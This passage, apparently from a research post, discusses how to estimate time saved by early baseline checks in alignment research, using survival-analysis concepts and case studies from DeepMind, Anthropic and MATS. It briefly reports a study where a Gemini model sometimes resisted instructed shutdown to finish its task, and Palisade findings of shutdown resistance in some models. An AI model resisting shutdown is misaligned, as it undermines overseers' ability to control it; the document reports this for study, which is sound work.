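The difference is in the direction that the invented example assumes, but it is much smaller. The evidence is also indirect, because the observatory grants the time in advance. Astronomers planned the short programmes to be short, whereas an early baseline check stops a project that was meant to be long. Patat and colleagues also excluded programmes that had collected very little data, which are the most similar to projects stopped early.

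Another problem is that counting too soon includes projects that are only slow to publish. Patat and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the programmes will eventually produce a paper. *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology* (2026) covers 57 trials of compounds whose development later stopped. One year after closing, 77% of the trials had no full publication or report, and after five years 40% still had none.

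Registers can work for smaller studies too. The Open Science Framework is a website where researchers can record a study plan without going through a committee. Ensinck and Lakens (2025), in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, sampled 169 studies registered there and found that 104 (61.5%) had been shared after at least four years. When asked why they hadn't shared the others, researchers most often cited practical problems such as lack of time and job changes, followed by null results and then rejection by reviewers.

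Where there is no register, one can still ask researchers what they left unpublished. The publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers for *Current practices in sharing null results*, and its definition of a null result included a new method that brings no significant improvement. Of them, 53% had worked on a project that produced only or mostly null results. Among those, 68% had shared such results or tried to, often in conversation or at a conference, and 30% had submitted them to a journal. Journals accepted a manuscript from 58% of those who submitted one, or about 17% of everyone who had worked on such a project.

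These are percentages of researchers, not of projects. A researcher with one null project in thirty years counts the same as one with twenty, so the survey can't be used to work out what share of projects had null results. Springer Nature recruited respondents through its own channels and accepted only people who had already published. People with strong feelings about null results may also have been more likely to reply. Respondents might not have counted two days' work that ended with a baseline as a project.

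### What carries over to alignment research

The share of clinical trials that stop early, 25% or 31%, is a poor estimate of the share of alignment projects that a baseline would end. Trials stop mostly because too few patients join, a problem that doesn't arise in a project that trains probes on stored activations. Only 12 of the 347 trials in the newest cohort (3.5%) stopped for futility.

The bias probably runs in the same direction in machine learning as in medicine, and it may well be stronger. A trial has a sponsor, staff, consenting patients and often a duty to report, all of which create a record. A two-week machine learning project has no ethics file or register entry, and may leave only a notebook and a few messages. The usual method in medicine, taking an old list of trials and finding out what happened to each one, can't be used here because nobody made a list.

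In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a remedy in which researchers would submit their plans in advance and a journal linked to the database would publish the results, whatever they were. This could keep teams from repeating one another's failures. However, Scher worried about the effort of writing up negative results, the time good researchers would spend reviewing them, and the private or hazardous work the database would have to omit. He concluded that the database did not seem like a very good idea and suggested cheaper steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

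Steinhardt doubts that most write-ups of failed projects are worth having. A researcher who tries an approach and fails has usually tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry it out (Steinhardt uses 0.1% as an illustration). The failure is weak evidence about the approach unless the researcher also learns what caused it, and Steinhardt thinks negative results with that kind of insight are already publishable. Scher similarly argues that a failed attempt is nearly worthless as evidence unless the reader trusts that the team was competent.

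This is a reasonable objection to publishing bare negative results, but a count of stopped projects needs only the fact that each project stopped, the date and the reason. It does not matter whether the team tried 0.1% of the possible versions or 50%, because the record is not meant to show whether the approach could work. Counting also avoids most of the drawbacks that worried Scher, since a team can report that "project 14" stopped on 3 March after performing worse than a linear probe, without describing the idea or writing a paper.

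The objection does limit what the count can show, because a team may stop a project that was not doomed. In the invented example, the record would contain 35 stops after a bad baseline result, without distinguishing the 32 correct stops from the 3 mistaken ones. The count therefore estimates d·s + (1 − d)·f, not d·s alone.

### Building an inception cohort

An inception cohort is a set of projects listed when they begin, so that abandoned ones stay in the count. Building one requires a rule for when a project enters, a record of its age at that point, regular follow-up and a plan for projects whose teams stop responding.

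A workable rule might be to list a project once somebody has named a question and a method and intends to spend at least a day on it. The entry has to come before the baseline result, or the list will omit projects that the baseline ends on their first afternoon.

Research on new businesses shows that a list made too late can miss many that fail early. In *Out of sight but not out of mind*, Yang and Aldrich (2012) analysed 1,100 American start-ups from a study that had found them by screening 31,845 adults for people trying to start a business. By the fourth yearly follow-up, only about half had registered with a government agency, at an average age of 18 months. About 10% had entered a large commercial directory, at an average age of 62 months. Start-ups on any such list survived much longer than the others, so a study that drew only on the lists would have greatly overstated how long new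 businesses survive. A lab would have the same problem if it listed projects only once they had a computing budget or a place on the group's website.

The cohort should also contain each project once. If the organisers find projects by asking individual researchers, a project with four members has four chances to enter. Yang and Aldrich correct for this by dividing each start-up's weight by its number of owners, which would also work for research teams.

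Listing everything a lab is working on today is the simplest way to start a count, but it misses most short projects. Suppose a lab starts 100 projects spread evenly over a year, of which 35 last one week and 65 last 26 weeks. On a typical day about 33 projects are in progress, and on average fewer than one is a one-week project. Judging by the list, we would estimate that 2% of projects stop in the first week, when the true figure is 35%.

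Statisticians call this left truncation. Even Yang and Aldrich's carefully built sample had this problem, because half of the start-ups were already about a year old at the first interview, and others of the same age had failed before anyone could interview their founders. To correct for it, they record when each start-up began and when it entered the sample, and count it only from its age at entry. This considerably lowered their estimate of the chance of survival, especially over the first 40 months. With the same method, a research project that is six weeks old when it enters the sample would help to estimate the chance of stopping in week seven or later, but not in the first six weeks.

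The correction cannot estimate how often projects stop at ages when none were observed. If no project enters the cohort during its first week, the rate of first-week stops stays unknown, and that may be the most important week for early baseline checks. The organisers should therefore keep adding projects as they start instead of relying on a single list. They also need a consistent definition of the start. Yang and Aldrich use the founder's first concrete action after thinking of the business. For a research project, the equivalent might be the first experiment or the first hour of reading for it.

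Yang and Aldrich used data from yearly interviews with founders. Projects that may last only days need much more frequent follow-up. The organiser could perhaps ask at a fortnightly group meeting whether each project is active, paused, finished, merged into another or stopped. For a stopped project, the organiser would record the date, the main reason and whether the team had seen a baseline result. The hours worked are also useful, but estimating the remaining hours from them takes a separate analysis.

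Projects often stop for more than one reason. In the trials that Speich and colleagues followed, 12 of the 49 that stopped for poor recruitment also had another reason for stopping. A team might drop a project because its method did worse than a linear probe, a member was leaving and a deadline was close. It would help to ask the team whether it would have continued if the method had beaten the probe. The answer would be a guess, but it is likely to be better on the day the project stops than a year later.

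A project can continue after someone leaves it. Among 648 founders who left their start-ups, 13% said that other people were still involved. Yang and Aldrich treated these start-ups as unobserved from the date the founder left and did not count them as failures. Someone tracking projects in a mentorship programme could do the same when a participant leaves and a colleague takes over the work.

Some teams will stop replying, so the organisers should decide in advance how to classify their projects. Speich and colleagues classified a trial as unclear if its register entry listed it as ongoing but its expected end date had passed and nobody had updated the entry for two years. They then contacted ethics committees and 89 investigators, partly to settle such cases, and received 61 replies. Only 13 of the 347 trials remained unclear.

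Without that work the uncertainty can be very large. *Results Reporting and Registry-Linked Publications Among Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation Studies* (Li and Li, 2026) covers the American register's entries for 493 studies of a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. The register listed 20 studies as terminated and 114 as having unknown status. The termination rate would be 4% if researchers had terminated none of the unknown studies and 27% if they had terminated all of them. The organisers of a cohort of alignment projects should report both extremes too. If they lose track of only 5 projects out of 100, the two figures will differ by five percentage points.

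The apparent lack of a paper is also weak evidence that a project has stopped. When Patat and colleagues asked astronomers why they had not published, 11% of the replies concerned programmes that had produced a paper, usually one that the observatory's database had not linked to the right programme. Organisers who count every project without a known paper as stopped will overstate how many stopped, and some of the projects they count may be close to a result.

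Even with perfect follow-up, a small cohort gives a rough estimate. If 35 out of 100 projects stop after a baseline result, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 26% to 45%. In the worked example, the top of that range would imply many more stopped projects than the bottom, and the hours each project would have used are also uncertain. A single alignment team is unlikely to start 100 projects in a year, so several teams would have to agree on the same entry rule and begin listing projects before they run their baselines.

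## Judging success stories and laboratory retrospectives

Building a cohort takes time, and until somebody has one, most of the evidence on early baseline checks will come from researchers describing their own projects. Somebody chose to tell each of these stories, so together they are a poor sample. But a single account can still contain dates and reasons that help with an estimate, if the reader looks for five things:

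- the date on which the team decided to stop or change course
- the result that prompted the decision, and when the team could first have had it
- what the author assumes would have happened otherwise
- anything else that pushed the team towards the same decision
- who chose to tell the story, and why

The date a project ended can be hard to find. For *Pulling the Plug*, Meservy and Niederman (2011) invited 58 information systems scholars to describe research projects they had abandoned, and 21 took part. Often nobody had openly decided to stop, and the scholars gave more and more time to promising projects until the others lapsed. One respondent described a review of earlier studies that took over a year of data collection and gave unconvincing results. The team redrafted the paper several times and aimed it at a lesser journal, and then everybody got busy. That project has at least three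 possible end dates, and the saving from an earlier check depends on which one we use.

The reasons were also mixed, and respondents blamed problems with co-authors more often than anything else, including weak results. We can't estimate from 21 volunteers in another field how often this happens in machine learning. But when a researcher says that a baseline ended a project, it is worth asking whether a collaborator was also leaving.

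### Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who were part of that effort, reported a test of whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting prompts from users who intend harm. The training data mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained.

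The main test used 3,850 prompts from other data sets, with jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage because a probe that relies on a few interpretable features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so should work better on new kinds of prompt.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 out of 1 on the new prompts. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. In the same post, the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for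 now.

In its December 2025 retrospective, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it could have progressed much faster in 2024 if it had measured its progress on objective tasks. Instead, it had tried to improve how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations for a given number of active features, and it was never clear what a better score meant.

The dates in these accounts limit how much time an earlier test could have saved. According to the retrospective, the team learned little about its main question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper on SAEs from October 2023. In a talk the day after the retrospective came out, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. These two periods overlap by about three months and together cover roughly nine, so the loss the team describes is between six and nine months of its SAE work.

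Converting this to hours requires knowing how many people did the work. The March 2025 post has eight authors. If each had spent 100 hours a month on SAEs (an invented figure, probably too high for the more senior ones), six months would come to 4,800 hours and nine months to 7,200.

An early test would have saved that much only if it had produced the same result and the team had acted on it, and both are doubtful. The experiment used SAEs from Gemma Scope, which the team released in August 2024. A test in January 2024 would have needed older SAEs, and the team could reasonably have blamed a bad result on the quality of those SAEs. Even in 2025, Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell the fundamental faults of SAEs from the fixable ones.

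The team also said that its probing results were "not enough to pivot on their own". It had seen negative results from parallel projects on steering, on removing knowledge from a model, and, in a mentorship programme, on other kinds of probing. The knowledge-removal work appeared in October 2024 and the steering work in January 2025. Someone running the harmful-intent test in early 2024 would have had only that one discouraging result. Crediting one check with the whole change of direction would be a mistake, and the accounts give no basis for estimating its share.

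Some of the hours spent on SAEs were useful too. While preparing the harmful-intent data, the researchers noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the probes. Without the SAEs, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on new prompts. The SAE work therefore contributed to the baseline's excellent score, although the team thinks it could have found the problem in other ways given more time.

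The December retrospective argues that other researchers should adopt a new way of working, and a story in which the old way wasted months helps that argument. But the researchers telling the story are also admitting their own error, which is a reason to believe the general picture. The talk adds a useful date but is not independent confirmation, since Nanda was presenting the same argument.

### The shutdown investigation

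The SAE team ran its baseline comparison late, so the months it regrets can at least be counted. In the shutdown investigation, the simple method came first and the work it replaced never began, so the time saved can only be estimated.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the investigation as brief but doesn't say how many hours it took. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The model had been instructed in advance to allow shutdown, but it complied immediately in only 84% of 1,000 episodes. In all the others, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Compliance was 100% when the prompt gave shutdown absolute precedence, even when the researchers told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. It was also 100% in a control experiment that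 kept the original instructions but requested shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers.

The saving here is the effort of analyzing the model's internals, which the team never started doing. The analysis had no start date, budget or plan, so the account gives no upper limit on the saving. The lower limit is zero or slightly less, because the team might never have done such a laborious analysis.

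The simple experiments seem to have been enough for the team to stop, because it only wanted to know whether this environment gave good evidence that models value their own survival. The experiments could not rule out a mild preference for survival, as the researchers acknowledge. A commenter on the post also objected that a model might still reason that shutdown gets in the way of its goals but give explicit instructions more weight. Changing the prompt cannot easily distinguish these explanations, though analyzing the model's internals might have.

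Palisade Research, which had first reported the behaviour, continued to study it and found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance without always eliminating it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's wording, then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Palisade might well have done all of this anyway, so it does not count against Google DeepMind's decision to stop. But counting all of the avoided analysis as saved effort assumes that nobody will need it later.

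Google DeepMind uses the case to illustrate its advice to begin with simple methods, so it had to be one in which a simple method worked. The retrospective does not report how often the team read a model's reasoning, learned nothing and had to use a more complicated method. In those projects, reading the reasoning first would have added to the hours worked.

### The assistant-persona project

The best-known story on the other side is the project on the "Assistant" persona, in which the researchers explored without a clear direction for a month or two before they found anything. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers had three open-weight models play up to 275 characters, averaged each model's activations for each character, and found the direction along which the characters differed most. Figures such as ghosts and bards were at one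 end, and consultants and reviewers were at the other, close to the model's normal behaviour. Some conversations made a model drift away from the normal end and behave strangely or harmfully. Keeping the activations within their usual range along that direction reduced this without harming the models' capabilities.

This was a valuable result, so ending the project early would have been a false stop. However, Google DeepMind's view that an early search for an objective task might have left it with nothing is untested, because nobody ran that version of the project. We can just as easily imagine the early task helping. The project eventually tested the direction it found against jailbreaks that persuade a model to adopt another persona. A team that began with those jailbreaks might have compared normal activations with role-playing ones in the first two weeks and found the direction sooner.

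This is more plausible because Lu and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which could have been a baseline in the first week. They subtracted the average activations of the role-playing characters from those of the normal Assistant. The resulting direction worked equally well in their experiments, and they recommend the method to people who want to repeat the work on other models.

But the researchers thought of the simple method only after they had learned from the more elaborate analysis what to compare. If someone had suggested the subtraction in week one, it would have tied with their method, and a strict rule would have required them to stop. Ma's random forest may also have benefited from hindsight. A baseline written down after a project ends can look much more obvious than it would have been at the start.

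The case is weak evidence of how often false stops happen, because a project that wanders for two months is more likely to appear in a paper or retrospective if it finds something. The rule in this case also required finding an objective task, not beating a baseline. At most, the case shows that a false stop can lose a lot of value, and nobody seems to have quantified it in hours.

The Google DeepMind team reports the story second-hand, with help from Lindsey. Because the story counts against the team's own advice, it is more credible than one the team had reason to look for. The team suggests that Lindsey's group can explore freely because it has unusually good research taste and early access to new frontier models. Early access can't be the whole explanation here, because the published experiments used models that anyone can download.

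### Steinhardt's change of pace

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt reports making little progress for over a year before he adopted his approach, and completing a project every four months on average afterwards. These figures don't show that the approach saves eight months per project, because the year of little progress doesn't measure how long a project took.

That would be wrong, because "little progress" does not mean one finished project, so there is no number to subtract from. Steinhardt also says that other changes contributed, but doesn't list them. People tend to overhaul their methods after an unusually bad period, which would often be followed by a better one anyway. He would also have had more experience by then.

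Steinhardt expects his ideas to at least double the productivity of someone who isn't already using something similar. If they exactly doubled his own, they let him finish a project every four months instead of every eight, saving four months on each. That figure is a rough conversion of his forecast, not a measurement. It also covers his whole approach, including doing the most informative tasks first, trying brute-force solutions, running simulations and looking for counterexamples. Baselines take up one short paragraph of the essay. Some of his examples are mathematical proofs, for which there may be no baseline to run.

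A smaller story in the same essay is more useful because it shows both when the evidence was available and roughly when Steinhardt acted on it. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before he realised that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had all the data he needed to see this after a couple of weeks. The months in between look like a clear case of wasted effort.

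An extra check might not have saved them, because he already had the information and had not stopped to consider it. Stories like this are a reason to use a lower value for s, the chance that a check reveals that a project is doomed and the team stops.

### When a later paper changes the verdict

All of these accounts treat the comparison that ended the work as settled, but such results can change. The steering result that influenced Google DeepMind's decision about SAEs has already been challenged.

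*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. A language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score ran from 0 to 2 and was low if the answer failed on any of the three. On the larger of the two models tested, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, scored 0.59, and SAEs scored 0.17. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines beat SAEs.

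Sixteen months later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. On the same benchmark and model, their SAE features scored close to LoRA. The title somewhat overstates the result, because they also found that SAEs were still not fully competitive with prompting.

The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
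|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 sampled from automatic descriptions of SAE features | Tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums |
| Link between concept and feature | The automatic description | The best matches between features and tags, keeping at most 50 |
| Steering method | Add the feature's direction to the activations | Set the feature to a fixed strength |
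| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Test instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| Layers of the larger model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

The choice of features and labels probably matters most. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their automatic descriptions and got results largely consistent with the original low score. Features selected by their own procedure did better, even with the old descriptions. Wu and colleagues had warned that SAEs performed poorly partly because of the automatic descriptions, which tend to capture individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

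Labelled data alone doesn't explain the difference, though. Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to pick the best SAE feature for each concept. This raised the average score for detecting concepts from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score did not improve. They started with each concept and looked for a matching feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the features and all the tags and kept the pairs that matched best. Tags with no good feature were therefore dropped before the test. Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a researcher needs.

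The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* instead of running LoRA on their own tags. Prompting did better on the tags than on the original concepts, possibly because the tags were simpler, and LoRA might have improved as well. An SAE that matches LoRA's *AxBench* score might therefore still do worse than LoRA on the same tags.

The two teams even disagree about what the first experiment did. Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one steering strength for all features, and present their own feature-by-feature tuning as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the best strength separately for every concept. If so, tuning explains less of the difference than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest.

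Suppose a team had dropped an SAE steering project in January 2025 because of *AxBench*. If the team wanted a practical way to control a model, it was right to stop, since prompting still works better. If it only needed to match LoRA, it might have succeeded after another year of work on labels. If it wanted to learn which features cause which behaviour, neither baseline was a good reason to stop. Jørgensen and Hansen think steering remains useful for such research, although they describe it as controlled damage to the model and less useful in production. The project could therefore count as doomed or as a false stop, depending on the baseline it had to beat and the year of the judgement.

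Anyone basing an estimate on a retrospective should therefore name the baseline and give the date of the verdict. It also helps to search for replies. Google DeepMind's decision still looks fairly sound after this reply, because prompting remains ahead and the team had other evidence, but a decision that depended on LoRA alone would look much less secure.

### Using retrospectives in an estimate

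The dates in an account put an upper limit on the hours saved only when the check came late. In that case, an early check could have saved at most the hours between the earliest possible check and the actual stop. When the check came early, as in the shutdown investigation, the account can at best show how long the check took, and the hours of work it avoided have to be estimated from another source.

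Retrospectives can also help in choosing a plausible range for other inputs, such as s or f, although they can't determine a value. The SAE story suggests that one bad result may not be enough to make a team stop, and the persona story shows how an apparently aimless project can succeed.

Collecting more success stories will not reveal the average saving across all projects. In the worked example, the check saves 285 hours for each doomed project it stops, but the average over all projects is 51 hours. If only the teams with a successful stop write about it, their stories will average 285 hours, and adding more of them will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 51.

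A lab could avoid this by listing projects when they start and answering the same five questions about each one when it ends, even if the check changed nothing.

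## Using project logs to estimate how long the work would have continued

AI safety mentorship programmes come close to keeping such a list, because they start many short projects at the same time, each with a mentor, a deadline and regular check-ins. MATS (2026), a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, supported 87 fellows in winter 2026 and 120 in its *Summer 2026* programme. According to its call for autumn applications, MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and the latest lasted ten weeks and ended on 4 December.

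The logs of similar projects that had no early check could provide an average for R, the hours that a project stopped by an early check would still have taken. R had the largest effect on the result in the worked example.

### What the programmes record and publish

MATS already collects much of the raw material for these estimates. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a cohort of 63 scholars who met their mentors at least once a week. Most also met a research manager, who helps with planning and can write progress reports for the mentor. Every scholar submitted a research plan halfway through the programme and gave a ten-minute talk at the end. *About my Job*, by a MATS research manager in London in 2025, describes weekly half-hour meetings about progress, future experiments and goals for the next week. Someone with access to the notes from these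 meetings could probably work out when each project changed direction.

Outsiders can't use project logs to estimate how long MATS projects would have continued, because MATS publishes very little about projects that changed or ended. Drew and colleagues found that fewer scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle by the end of the programme. They took this as a sign that scholars had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly", but they don't report the number of pivots. Scholars also estimated how many productive hours their research managers had gained them over ten weeks, with a median of 10 hours and an average of 21.

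*MATS fellow selection* (2026) draws on applications, mentors' evaluations, reviews of research plans and alumni publications from five cohorts, but its main findings concern admissions and mentors' ratings. A related analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, covers the jobs, funding and publications of 123 former fellows. MATS also puts talks and posters online, which show what a project became but not the work the fellow abandoned.

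AI Safety Camp, which forms online teams around research proposals, has published something closer to a log. For one edition, it posted 14 teams' original proposals and end-of-camp summaries, so a reader can look for plans that changed. These documents probably don't show which week a team changed course or how many hours it had worked by then. AI Safety Camp (2025) published a list of project outputs for its 2025 edition.

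A complete log is possible if the funder requires one. In *Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo (2022) studied laboratories that determined the three-dimensional structures of proteins between 2000 and 2015, in a $1.3 billion programme of the US National Institutes of Health. The funder required the laboratories to collect and share their data, which produced a daily record of every protein they attempted. The record covers 335,553 proteins and 961,260 experimental trials, of which 98% failed.

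The laboratories tried 71% of the proteins only once, so a typical protein received no further trials. The average was about 1.9 further trials because the other 29% received more than six each. If the remaining hours of AI projects are similarly uneven, a few long projects will largely determine R, and a small log may not contain any of them. Alignment projects are also harder to log than protein trials, which followed the same sequence of stages every time.

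### The sparse autoencoder probing project

Part of one MATS project's log can be reconstructed from public documents. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels began the project in a two-week sprint under Nanda to find out whether SAEs could help people train better probes. Their first write-up covered more than 60 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message was spam or whether ChatGPT had written a text.

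An ordinary probe could use all roughly 3,500 numbers in a layer's activations, while the SAE probe used only the 100 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes. This discards information, but Kantamneni and Engels expected it to help the probe avoid learning accidental patterns when training data were scarce or mislabelled.

Kantamneni and Engels compared the SAE probe with whichever of five baseline methods had done best on the test data. This favoured the baselines, but they had also chosen the SAE using test results, which favoured the SAE. The SAE probe won 27% of the comparisons, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. In a separate test with 30% of the training labels flipped, it beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

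Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues later expanded the work into a paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and withdrew that conclusion. They used 113 datasets and again five baseline methods, but changed the question to whether a practitioner who picks a method by its score on validation data, which are examples set aside for that purpose, would do better on the test data with SAE probes among the options. On average, adding SAE probes did not improve the practitioner's results. With plentiful data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly.

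This helps explain how a method can beat the baseline 27% of the time and still add nothing. Practitioners benefit only from the wins they can predict from the validation data, and otherwise do better to use the baseline every time.

Stronger baselines removed most of the other apparent advantages. During the sprint, one SAE feature had shown that the ChatGPT texts in a dataset ended with a full stop more often than the human ones, an accidental clue like the question marks in Google DeepMind's data. Another feature seemed to identify mislabeled sentences in a widely used grammar dataset. Kantamneni and Engels later found that logistic regression probes worked as well in these cases. SAE probes also improved when they used every token (word or part of a word) in a text instead of only the last one, but most of that advantage disappeared when a logistic regression probe could also use every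 token.

The sprint used SAEs that Google DeepMind released in August 2024, and the paper came out in February 2025. The first write-up must fall between those dates, so the conclusion reversed within about six months. Kantamneni and colleagues published the final version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025.

The project's log would need to show how hard the team tuned each method and how it decided which one won, as well as whether it ran a baseline. If the log showed only that the team ran a baseline in the first two weeks and then decided to continue, an analyst would count the project as having passed its check. But the early check was inconclusive, even though it included five methods and a selection rule that helped them.

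Kantamneni and Engels compared SAE probes with logistic regression on flipped labels in both their first write-up and the later paper, but found an advantage for SAE probes only in the first. The name of the baseline is therefore not enough to explain the result. They said in the first write-up that they had not optimised much in this setting. However, the paper also used a different SAE and more datasets, so better tuning may not explain the change.

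Not all the work after the sprint should be counted as effort that a better check would have saved. SAE probes never gave a consistent advantage, so the project was doomed by the definition used here, but it still produced a conference paper. It also seems to be the mentorship project whose probing results contributed to Google DeepMind's decision on SAEs. If the sprint had included the stronger comparisons, the researchers might have stopped with a blog post or written the same paper a few months sooner. The public documents don't say how many hours they worked, so the upper limit on the saving can only be given in months.

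### The fields a log needs

A useful log needs six fields, most of which the public documents can fill for the SAE probing project.

| Field | What to record | SAE probing project |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Date of the first reading or experiment | First day of the sprint, in August 2024 or later |
| Weekly hours | Each person's hours on this project | Unknown |
| Each baseline | Date, method, tuning effort on both sides, and the rule for judging the winner | In the sprint, the best of five methods on test data; in the paper, ten settings for each method and a choice by validation score |
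| Decision | Continue, change or stop, with the date | Continue after the sprint |
| Reason | The main reason and any others | Promising results with scarce or mislabelled data |
| Next project | What the team did next, and when | A longer version of the same study |

A log can record tuning effort as hours or as the number of settings tried. If a team spends 100 hours tuning its own method and one hour tuning the baseline, a win for its method is weak evidence, and so is a loss if the effort is the other way round. Weekly hours need a separate entry because a full-time fellow also spends time on seminars, applications and other projects. Recording the next project shows how the team used the hours freed by stopping, and whether the old project continued under another name.

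Who keeps the log could affect its accuracy. Drew and colleagues point out that scholars may not want to reveal problems to a mentor who will judge whether they can stay on. A scholar might therefore leave out a loss to a baseline. A research manager who has no part in those decisions would probably get franker answers, and could write the entries at the weekly meeting. If this took five minutes per fellow each week (an invented figure), logging a cohort of 120 would take 100 hours over ten weeks.

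### Estimating the remaining hours

Suppose an early check stops a project at the end of its first week. To estimate R, the organisers look for similar projects that had no early check and were still running at the same age. After the programme, they run the baseline on these projects themselves and keep only those where it gives a bad result. Sound projects often continue for a long time because they are going well, so including them would usually make R too high. The organisers then average the hours that the remaining projects used after their first week.

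The table shows six invented projects that meet these conditions. Each has one researcher who works 40 hours a week in a ten-week programme.

| Project (invented) | Total hours in the log | Hours after week one | Why the log ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | The researcher stopped |
| B | 200 | 160 | The researcher stopped |
| C | 240 | 200 | The researcher stopped |
| D | 320 | 280 | The researcher stopped |
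| E | 400 | 360 so far | The programme ended |
| F | 400 | 360 so far | The programme ended |

The four finished projects average 180 hours, but this leaves out the two longest, E and F. Counting E and F as if they had stopped on the last day raises the average to 240 hours, which is still too low if they continued. If E went on for another 300 hours and F for another 600, the true average would be 390 hours, more than twice the first estimate.

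Statisticians call E and F censored, meaning that observation ended before the projects did. Standard survival methods can use the data from such projects up to that point, but no method can recover what happened after week ten from a log that stops there. The 240 hours measure only the time a check would release within the programme. They would equal R if every researcher had to drop the project on the programme's last day.

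Many MATS fellows can continue their projects after the main programme ends. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 50 scholars applied for an extension of almost sixteen weeks and MATS accepted 36. Some fellows from summer 2026 could stay for six months or more. Following only the extended projects would introduce a new bias, because MATS didn't choose them at random. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that selection depended partly on mentors' endorsements and the quality of the research plans. Projects E and F, which a baseline beats, might be less likely than the average project to get an extension. To avoid this bias, the organisers would have to contact everyone, including people who carried on without support.

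Deciding which projects are similar enough to compare is also hard. Projects under the same mentor are a natural choice, since most mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort had at least some influence on what their scholars worked on. However, a mentor who believes in early checks may have no unchecked projects, and other mentors may differ in many other ways. Matching fellows by the strength of their applications seems unlikely to solve this. *MATS fellow selection* found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, and ratings are probably easier to predict than the length of a project. Randomly assigning which projects get early checks would remove the need for matching.

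### Projects that had to last long enough to be checked

Comparing the total hours of logged projects that ran a baseline with those of projects that never did can give a badly wrong estimate, even when every team behaves in the same way.

In an invented log, 20 researchers working alone all plan to run a baseline at the end of week four. Eight stop after two weeks, at 80 hours, because of bugs or missing data. The other 12 run the baseline. Six lose to it and stop at 160 hours, and six beat it and continue to the end of the programme at 400 hours. Projects with a baseline use 280 hours on average, and projects without one use 80. This difference arises because the short projects end before their baseline is due, so it does not show that running a baseline adds 200 hours to a project.

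Comparing how long checked and unchecked projects lasted creates a bias, because a project in the checked group could not have ended before its check. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. The remedy is to pick a fixed age, such as the end of week one, and group the projects still running at that age by whether they have run a baseline by then. A project stays in its group even if it runs a baseline later.

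The admissions process can produce a similar distortion. In winter 2023–24, Nanda accepted 30 people into a training phase that ended with a two-week sprint in pairs, and 10 of them progressed to the main programme. The accepted pairs continued their sprint projects. A log that began on the first day of the main programme would miss the other sprint projects. An inception cohort would include them, with a note if a project ended because the pair was not admitted.

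### Counting from the start of the project

Counting hours only from the check can also be misleading. Suppose one researcher runs a baseline at the end of week one, finds that it beats their method, and spends another week confirming the result before stopping. A second researcher on a similar project runs the same baseline at the end of week six and stops that afternoon. The first worked 40 hours after the check and the second worked none, so the late check appears more efficient, even though the first project took 80 hours in total and the second took 240.

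The same mistake can bring the estimate of R close to zero, because researchers who lose to a baseline late in a project often have little left to do after their own check. R should count the hours they worked after the project age at which an early check would have stopped them. In the example, those are the 200 hours between the end of week one and the end of week six. Subtracting the 40 hours that the first researcher spent on confirmation leaves a saving of 160 hours.

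### Evidence that people stop late

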